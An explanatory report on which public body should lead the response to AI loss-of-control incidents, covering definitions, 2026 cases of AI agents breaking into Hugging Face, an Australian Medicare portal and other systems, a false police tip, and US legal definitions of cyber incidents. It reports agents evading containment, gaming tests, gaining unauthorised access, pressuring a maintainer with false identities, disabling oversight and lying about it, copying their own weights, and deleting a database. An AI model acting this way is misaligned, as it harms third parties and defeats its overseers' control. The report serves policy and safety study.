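# Which government agency leads the response to an AI loss-of-control incident

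## What a loss-of-control incident is and what leading the response involves

An AI loss-of-control incident occurs when an AI system acts outside its operator's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. The systems most likely to cause one are AI agents, which act through tools, accounts or networks over many steps, often with little human supervision. Usually the company that built or runs an agent can stop it. If the company fails to do so, a public body has to take charge. Which body leads, and what powers it has, depends largely on whether the law treats the event as a cyber incident, a defective product, a declared government emergency, or an AI incident that developers must report.

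### Definitions of loss of control

Experts disagree on how serious an incident must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the term only when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and people can regain control only with extreme effort or losses, or not at all. An agent that misbehaves for an hour until an engineer switches it off does not qualify, because it was easy to stop.

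Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow, even if control can be recovered. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, is broader still. Its list of loss-of-control behaviour, as summarised in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), includes operating beyond the intended scope and acting contrary to human instruction, which an operator might well be able to stop at once.

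*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also widens the term to cover societies that passively cede control to AI systems, for instance by relying too heavily on AI for important decisions. Passive loss of control may matter a great deal, but it has no clear starting point at which anyone could call an agency, so the question of who leads a response arises for active loss of control.

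In the first hours of an event, nobody may know whether control can be regained, so a response plan tied to the strict definition could start too late. A plan tied to the senators' wording would start all the time. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, have since proposed a warning scale. It runs from level 0 (normal operation) through level 2 (isolated incidents in systems already in use) to level 5, where control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. However, the scale measures how worried to be about AI systems in general and does not specify when a duty officer should declare an emergency.

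Milder events are called control incidents. The term comes from practices for AI developers that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and National Security Agency (NSA) published on 16 October 2026. They apply it to significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set. The official term is "SI control incident", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" (AI), while keeping the existing statutory definition (the full order is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has likewise become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is the Commerce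 Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The likelihood of a full loss of control is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak and warns that overestimating them could distract regulators from more immediate harms, though it supports continued monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February, before that summer's incidents, that current systems posed no immediate risk of this sort. Less serious control incidents already happen, and a government that has not decided who handles them is unlikely to have decided who would handle a full loss of control.

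### Misalignment, safety and security

An AI system may undermine human control because a person designed it or told it to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the more common concern is misalignment, where the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, without an outside attacker.

Misalignment can arise in ordinary training, without malice or consciousness in the system. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, which is called goal misspecification. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but didn't make them more accurate. A system may also draw the wrong general lesson from good examples, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored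 it and went to the old spot.

Public bodies tend to specialise in either safety or security. Product regulators and accident investigators deal with safety, so they look for a malfunction, design fault or error that caused harm without an attacker. Cyber agencies, police forces and intelligence services deal with security, so they look for an attacker.

Single agencies also make this distinction internally. NIST is revising its main guide to incident response and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, is considering splitting the AI material into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part A is easier to start. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST computer scientist notes that the working definition the guide shares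 with CISA's playbook already covers an AI system as a victim or target. In-Q-Tel (2026), a firm that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, sorts AI incidents in much the same way. It classes backdoors and poisoned training data as "intentional", and unauthorised decisions by the AI itself as "unintentional", alongside user error.

CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role stayed more or less the same. It focuses primarily on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, whereas South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate.

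An incident caused by a misaligned agent can be both an intrusion and a malfunction. If the agent breaks into another company's server, the server's owner sees an intrusion and calls the cyber agency, while the agent's developer sees a malfunction in its own product. For some time, they may not know that they are dealing with the same event.

### The jobs within a response

"Response" covers at least six jobs, and they call for different skills and powers.

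- Receiving notice is the job of taking the formal report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.
- Technical containment stops the system from acting further or spreading, whether or not anyone has found the cause. The October practices, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out, call for shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials that the agent obtained.
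- Investigation establishes what the agent did and why. It depends on evidence that a hasty clean-up could destroy: logs, blocked actions, and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.
- Consequence management deals with the effects on people and services, whatever the cause. Some of those effects may come from the response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that cutting off digital infrastructure could set off a supply-chain catastrophe.
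- Public information means telling people what has happened and what they should do. The October practices advise operators to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.
- The decision to restart settles when the system may run again. Operators should first check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Gruetzemacher adds that responders must eliminate the threat before they relax containment, since a hostile system might have left dormant copies behind.

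Nothing requires one body to do all six. Under the October practices, the company running the agent contains it and investigates. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the company's senior leadership also decides on the restart. Several agencies share even the task of receiving notice. Legally required cyber incident reports go to CISA, while voluntary reports on control incidents go to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

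The agency that leads the response is the one that coordinates the others. It can leave forensic work to investigators and technical judgement to specialists, as long as it decides who does what, in what order, and on whose information. This role differs from that of a regulator, which enforces rules on a sector, and from that of a technical adviser.

Besides coordinating the response, someone must be able to order a developer to shut down a model, a cloud company to cut off a customer's servers, or a network operator to block traffic. The agency that coordinates may not have that power. FedScoop described CAISSI's predecessor as industry's primary point of contact in government, working through voluntary standards and agreements. Such a body might hear of an incident first and understand it best, but still have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

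The lead agency needs more authority as the incident escalates. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures against a hostile AI system into three classes. Class 0 covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, much of which a developer can do on its own premises. Class 1 includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. Class 2 extends to shutting down electricity and industrial production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. He argues that preparing for such escalation requires national-security-level authorisation. Few agencies well placed to manage a class 0 event could lawfully order a class 2 measure, so another agency might have to take over the lead during the response.

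### Four test cases

Which agency has a claim to lead depends on the facts of the incident, as four cases illustrate. Only the copies case meets the strict definition of loss of control from the start. The escape, permissions and in-house cases begin as control incidents and meet that definition if the developer cannot stop the system.

In the escape case, an agent leaves the environment in which its developer is testing it and enters another organisation's systems. This has happened. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The author, who co-founded a company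 that sells security services, puts the true total above 80. The lower figure is safer because it rests on the developers' own disclosures.

In the permissions case, an agent with valid credentials uses access its operator gave it to do something nobody intended, such as moving money or deleting records. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the small example of a purchasing agent that places an order when the company only wanted it to compare offers. Tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 are a partial precedent. The testers deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and in 10 of 122 runs agents used that access for unauthorised actions against real projects and people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer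 refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. An agent moving enough money to alarm a finance ministry is still hypothetical.

In the in-house case, a model that a developer uses only inside the company, perhaps to write code or run experiments, acts against instructions but affects nothing outside. This has happened before. By TechRadar's count, about half of the disclosed incidents reached no outside party. Laboratory work suggests more serious cases are possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Because an in-house incident harms no one outside the company, no outsider has a reason to complain, and a government would probably learn of it only from the developer or from an employee who spoke up.

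In the hypothetical copies case, copies of a model run on rented servers in several countries, under nobody's control. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps towards this, such as passing the identity checks required to open a cloud account. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model given the opportunity copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. The October practices recommend that operators closely monitor any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. Once copies are running elsewhere, an order to the developer achieves little, because the developer can switch off only the machines it controls. The other servers belong to companies that may not know their customer is an AI model, and they are in countries whose authorities operate under different laws.

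## Who responded when AI agents acted without authorisation in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered or interfered with other organisations' systems during training or testing. None of these events was a full loss of control, because the developers could still shut their agents down once they noticed. Most fit the escape case. The developers and the affected organisations handled nearly all of the response themselves, and the first public body to learn of an incident was usually whichever one they happened to contact.

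### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, the company was testing how well its models could hack, with certain safeguards switched off. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for the test answers.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent over several days, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. It removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. Its chief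 executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that people expect such attacks to come from governments or hacker groups rather than a well-known American company.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and both companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public the next day.

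In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice it until after the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI's monitoring did raise the alert, but six days after the break-in had ended and three days after the victim had announced it.

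Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents inside OpenAI's research systems, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added new controls. Up to this point, events resembled the in-house case, and OpenAI alone could decide whether to restart. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the open internet.

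OpenAI took several more days to shut down the model behind most of the activity. It blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found another version from the same family and shut it down. Although OpenAI controlled all of the machines involved, it needed nine days after linking its agents to the break-in to be sure it had switched off the whole family.

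OpenAI's account of its initial response lists the outside parties it worked with: lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, the supplier of the compromised software, and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. It does not mention a government agency. The FBI had the victim's report, but the most detailed knowledge of what the agents had done stayed with OpenAI and its advisers.

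METR and Redwood carried out the nearest thing to an independent investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI commissioned the review and limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of June and early July and everything OpenAI did after the alert on 19 July. The review is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but provides much less evidence of how well the company responded.

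One commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted a neutral body to have the same kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and for the law to require it if companies refuse. METR made a milder request. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

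OpenAI also concluded that it had lacked a clear internal lead. It wrote in its report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so the response may need several specialist teams. A new protocol will specify which team can pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI's description of the protocol does not mention notifying a government.

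### The Medicare portal in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

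After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed past activity and had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

The message went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. After the weekend, the agency's security staff began checking whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and rated the impact as low. They told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. ASD contacted OpenAI the next day and helped arrange a call for 22 September with the company's security team in San Francisco.

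The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. That day, a member of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security said it had not, because staff had concentrated on getting the incident "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". He offered to contact the institute the following week.

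This response was reasonable given how the agency had classified the event. The email described a server vulnerability, so the people who deal with vulnerable servers handled it, and did so competently. Different specialists were needed to determine why the agent had behaved that way and whether OpenAI had other agents doing the same elsewhere. Those specialists became involved only after a political adviser foresaw that someone would ask when they had been told.

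Officials also had to work out who would inform the public. On 18 September the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the head of information security said he would ask the company to agree that neither side would disclose anything without the other's consent. The government and OpenAI were still establishing the facts while they negotiated when to make the announcement.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said OpenAI wrote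 to the agency's technical staff rather than to ministers because its own people saw the breach as a technical matter. He added that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its voluntary disclosures and would welcome a mandatory one.

By then OpenAI was responding faster. Kwon said it now monitored training in real time and had told the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Unless those organisations share what they know or report to the same body, only OpenAI can see the whole pattern of incidents.

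The Australian government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. In October it was considering whether to require reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and whether the breach had broken Australian law. Information Age reported that by late November the breach had strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Anthropic, Google and the State Department forms

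The Hugging Face incident also led Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had hacked into other organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. It disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed some records, and in August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic (2026) found a fourth breach, from January. One of the most safety-conscious developers therefore had an agent inside someone else's systems by January and did not know until the summer.

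Members of Congress tried to find out more. In August the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic to ask when it had learned of the incidents, when it had contacted the affected companies and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including one about disclosure to government bodies. A company doesn't have to answer such letters, though they can embarrass it.

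In Anthropic's next incident, on 18 July, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. This was closer to the permissions case than to a break-in, since the agent used a form that was open to anyone.

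Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip through a city police force's website. It ended the automated testing process responsible, told the police on 7 October and also notified the White House. A spam filter had kept the tip from investigators, and the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. They still called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police force became the main public body responding to a fault in an AI model because the model happened to use its website.

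Much less is known about Google's case. Its Gemini model gained access to the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. Anthropic's fourth breach was about four months earlier, although the article calls Google's the first known incident of its kind. TechRadar lists US State Department forms among the systems that developers' agents affected, but it gives no date and names no agency that followed up.

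### How long it took to tell a public body

| Incident | Date of event | Date of discovery | Date government was told | Public body that took it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19–20 July (OpenAI) | By 16 July, by the victim | The FBI was notified |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Services Australia, then ASD, a task force and a parliamentary committee |
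| Break-ins at other organisations (Anthropic) | One in January; three others before 30 July | Three in late July; one in August | Unclear; public from 30 July | Members of the House of Representatives |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police; White House also notified |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear; publicly confirmed about four months later | Unclear |

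The security executive writing in TechRadar gives three figures for how slow the developers were: 84 days for Australia, 72 days for Philadelphia and roughly four months for Google. Each figure measures a different interval, so comparing them requires care.

The Australian figure runs from the breach to the notification and matches the dates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), 18 June and 10 September. But 18 June is the US date of the breach, and 10 September is the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both, the gap is 83 days. The Philadelphia figure is right, but stops when Anthropic discovered the tip. The police waited another nine days, for a total of 81. The Google figure ends when the company confirmed the breach, so it cannot be used to work out when Google found out or when it told the three companies.

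### What US agencies did

The FBI could investigate the Hugging Face break-in if someone had committed a crime, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no one at OpenAI asked its agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the current statute (*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

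Others disagree. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, and that developers now know what their agents might do. Each new disclosure strengthens his argument. It would help a prosecutor after an incident, but it does little for an official who needs to stop an agent immediately.

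Some of the people Johnson interviewed preferred the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, then investigate and fine the developer. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit group, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI calls the case meritless. All of these approaches assign blame once the facts are known, but none puts anyone in charge of a response.

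CISA has been more active against people who use AI agents for cyberattacks. On 30 November it warned that attackers were using agents to speed up intrusions, and said it had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The FBI had warned about one of these tools on 13 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes both warnings, which concern agents that follow a malicious user's instructions. For agents that act against their own developer's instructions, federal agencies' main output so far is the set of voluntary practices from October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls these the government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments.

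### Would a lead agency have helped?

The companies and their victims arguably managed without a lead government agency. Hugging Face removed the intruder before anyone knew where it had come from. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in within about a day of its alert. Services Australia took its portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw. No one has reported serious harm, and OpenAI's response time fell from 83 days in the Medicare case to 48 hours in New South Wales without a new law or agency.

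This record looks weaker on closer inspection. Hugging Face, a technology company with a capable security team, is the only victim known to have caught the agent without outside help. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police learned what had happened from the developer. The agents' goals probably also help explain the lack of serious harm. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test, and the agent in Australia was looking for health statistics. An agent with a more destructive goal could have used the same access to do far more harm.

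The delays are an argument for having a lead agency, though it could have shortened only part of them. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. For the false police tip, the figure was 72 of 81 days. Better monitoring by the developer would cut that time, and an agency could help only if it had the power to require or inspect that monitoring.

Naming a lead agency could have helped more after the breach was discovered. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it wrote to anyone in Australia, partly because it had no agreed standard for when to report. A named recipient and a deadline would have removed that uncertainty and kept the report from going to an unread inbox. But Australia already had a National Cyber Security Coordinator, who heard nothing for nine days after the email arrived because the agency that received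 it treated the breach as a low-impact vulnerability. Naming a lead would achieve little unless the staff who receive the first report also know which events to pass on.

A single recipient for incident reports might also have connected the two parts of the Hugging Face incident earlier. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service, and by 16 July Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unidentified agent. If both companies had reported to the same office, it could have asked OpenAI whether the agent was one of its own. That would have saved at most four days, but during that time, on 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests were gaining further access to the company's own infrastructure.

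These incidents don't show whether a public body could have forced a developer to act, because OpenAI and Anthropic halted the activity themselves once they found it. Hugging Face could block the agents from its servers and call the police, but it couldn't shut down the models, which were running on OpenAI's machines. If OpenAI had disputed the evidence or decided to finish its tests first, Hugging Face would have needed someone with the authority to order a shutdown.

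## Does an AI acting within its permissions count as a cyber incident?

US agencies have established procedures for cyber incidents, so the quickest way to put someone in charge of responding to a misbehaving AI agent may be to treat the event as one. That works for an agent that breaks into another company's servers. It is less clear whether it works for an agent that deletes records or moves money with credentials its operator gave it. Some federal definitions cover only events that happen "without lawful authority", and such an agent arguably has that authority. This argument fails under several definitions, but it has some merit under the two that matter most to private companies: the one CISA works under and the one that determines which incidents companies must report.

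### The federal definitions

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act sets rules for federal agencies' own computer systems. Under 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2), an event is an incident if it meets either of two tests. It meets the jeopardy test if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It meets the policy test if it violates the law, a security policy, a security procedure or an acceptable use policy, or imminently threatens to do so. The words "without lawful authority" appear only in the jeopardy test. NIST's main guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), follows this definition.

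CISA's definition, in 6 U.S.C. 650, is narrower. It includes the jeopardy test, with the words about lawful authority, but not the policy test. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) adopts this definition but excludes events that only threaten to jeopardise a system. It requires covered companies to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. This duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

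Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, sets out how federal agencies divide the work of responding to a cyber incident. Its definition of a cyber incident does not mention lawful authority. The definition covers events "occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that jeopardise computers, networks, the information on them or the physical infrastructure they control.

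Two other definitions are in use. NIST's glossary entry for *security incident* takes its wording from FIPS 200, a mandatory standard for federal systems. It combines a policy test with a jeopardy test that omits the words "without lawful authority". The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies, adapted the jeopardy test for AI in a voluntary playbook. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, quotes the playbook's definition. That definition covers events that jeopardise, again "without lawful authority", an AI system, any other system that the AI enables or created, or the information stored on them. An earlier CISA version, used in an exercise that SecurityWeek reported, did not include that phrase and instead required the incident to be serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and need intervention.

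| Definition | Contains "without lawful authority"? | Is a policy violation enough? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2) | Yes, in the jeopardy test only | Yes | Federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them |
| 6 U.S.C. 650 | Yes | No | Defines terms for CISA's work; places no duty on companies by itself |
| CIRCIA | Yes, through 6 U.S.C. 650 | No | Covered critical infrastructure companies, once the final rule takes effect |
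| Directive 41 | No | No | Federal executive agencies |
| FIPS 200 | No | Yes | Federal agencies |
| JCDC playbook | Yes | No | Nobody |

Neither US statute defines the phrase. It is probably meant to exclude ordinary or lawful interference with a computer, such as a technician taking a server offline for repairs or police copying a disk under a warrant. The phrase isn't essential to a cyber law, and the European Union's NIS2 Directive omits it.

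### The argument from lawful authority

The argument that an agent acting within its permissions cannot cause a cyber incident runs as follows:

1. A cyber incident requires jeopardy without lawful authority.
2. An agent's authority comes from the access that its operator grants.
3. An agent that stays within that access has lawful authority.
4. Therefore, nothing the agent does within that access is a cyber incident.

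Three of the definitions can cover an AI acting within its permissions. Directive 41 and FIPS 200 do not require a lack of lawful authority, and 44 U.S.C. 3552 includes policy violations as an alternative test. Suppose a federal agency gives an AI agent full access to its case files so that it can sort them, and the agent deletes some. If the agency's policy forbids deleting case files, the deletion is an incident under the statute even though the agent's credentials allowed it. Because the statute refers to an "occurrence" that violates a policy, nobody has to show that a person broke the policy or that the agent intended to.

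The policy test works only when a policy covers what the agent did. Anthropic's instructions, for example, did not rule out filling in the Philadelphia police tip form. Operators will keep leaving such gaps because they cannot list everything an agent might try. The test is also written for federal systems, so it does not help a private company decide whether to call CISA when its agent breaks the company's own rules.

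An operator can give an AI authority only over systems the operator controls. OpenAI could let its agents do what they liked on its own test machines, but it could not authorise them to act on Hugging Face's servers. An agent that finds a working password still needs permission to use it. An operator's mistakes don't extend its authority either. According to TechRadar, the models in Anthropic's break-ins had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. Even if Anthropic had authorised an attack on a simulated company, it had no authority to approve one on a real company.

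The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an agent that stays within its technical access always has lawful authority. In May 2026, for example, an AI agent deleted an entire production database and its backups at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The agent was working on a routine task and deleted the data in response to mismatched credentials. Nobody had broken in or stolen anything, and the chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm them.

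#### What the courts have said about valid access

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the argument its best legal support. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, which his department's policy forbade. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of exceeding his authorised access. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they merely have an improper reason to look at information they may otherwise see. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, and the PocketOS agent had the access it used.

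The dissenting justices thought that permission depends on purpose. They pointed out that a valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Eurasia Review similarly argues that an agent's account may have permission to use a tool even though the task does not authorise every use of it.

*Van Buren* is weaker support than it looks. It interprets a criminal law, and the majority worried that a broad reading would turn millions of ordinary computer users into criminals. Calling an event an incident punishes nobody, so there is less reason to read that definition narrowly. The court also left open whether only technical barriers can put data off limits or whether contracts and policies can too. If policies count, an operator's written instructions could put a database off limits even if the software would let the agent in.

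Most importantly, the case was about obtaining information, not destroying it. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a systems administrator who had sabotaged his employer's systems, including by deleting backups. He argued that his job gave him full access and routinely involved deleting files. The court ruled that permission to delete files as part of the job did not cover the damage he had done. An agent that wipes a database while fixing a login problem is in a similar position, although the administrator acted on purpose and the agent may not have intended anything.

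Security agencies already treat the abuse of valid access as their responsibility. IT Brew notes that NIST and CISA have published frameworks for managing insider threats, meaning harm from people who have legitimate access. CISA, the NSA and partner agencies in four other countries have also issued guidance that lists "behavioral misalignment" among the cybersecurity risks of agents, according to TechTarget. Guidance can't change a statutory definition, but it suggests that CISA would be willing to respond to an incident in which an AI acted within its permissions.

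The better reading is that a credential is good evidence of authority but doesn't prove that every action taken with it was authorized. An operator who lets an agent delete files has not agreed to lose the company's database. But until a court, Congress or CISA adopts this reading, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that no incident had occurred and no report was due.

Payments raise a separate difficulty, because even a payment that an agent had no authority to make might not jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any information or system. Under 44 U.S.C. 3552, integrity means guarding against "improper information modification or destruction". Deleting a database clearly fits that description, but a payment that the bank's software processes correctly and records accurately may not.

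### The control incident as a separate category

The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA treat control incidents as a separate kind of event, so identifying one doesn't require deciding whether the agent had lawful authority. In a control incident, an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise limits that set the scope of its task or ensure human oversight. These limits may be "explicit or implicit", as National Law Review reports, so an agent can cause a control incident by breaking an unwritten rule. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

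The agencies contrast control incidents with cyber incidents, citing the definition in 44 U.S.C. 3552. A cyber incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent compromises someone else's server. The examples outside the cyber domain include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outside parties and movements of physical machinery. The agencies thus appear to agree that a payment can be a serious failure of control without being a cyber incident.

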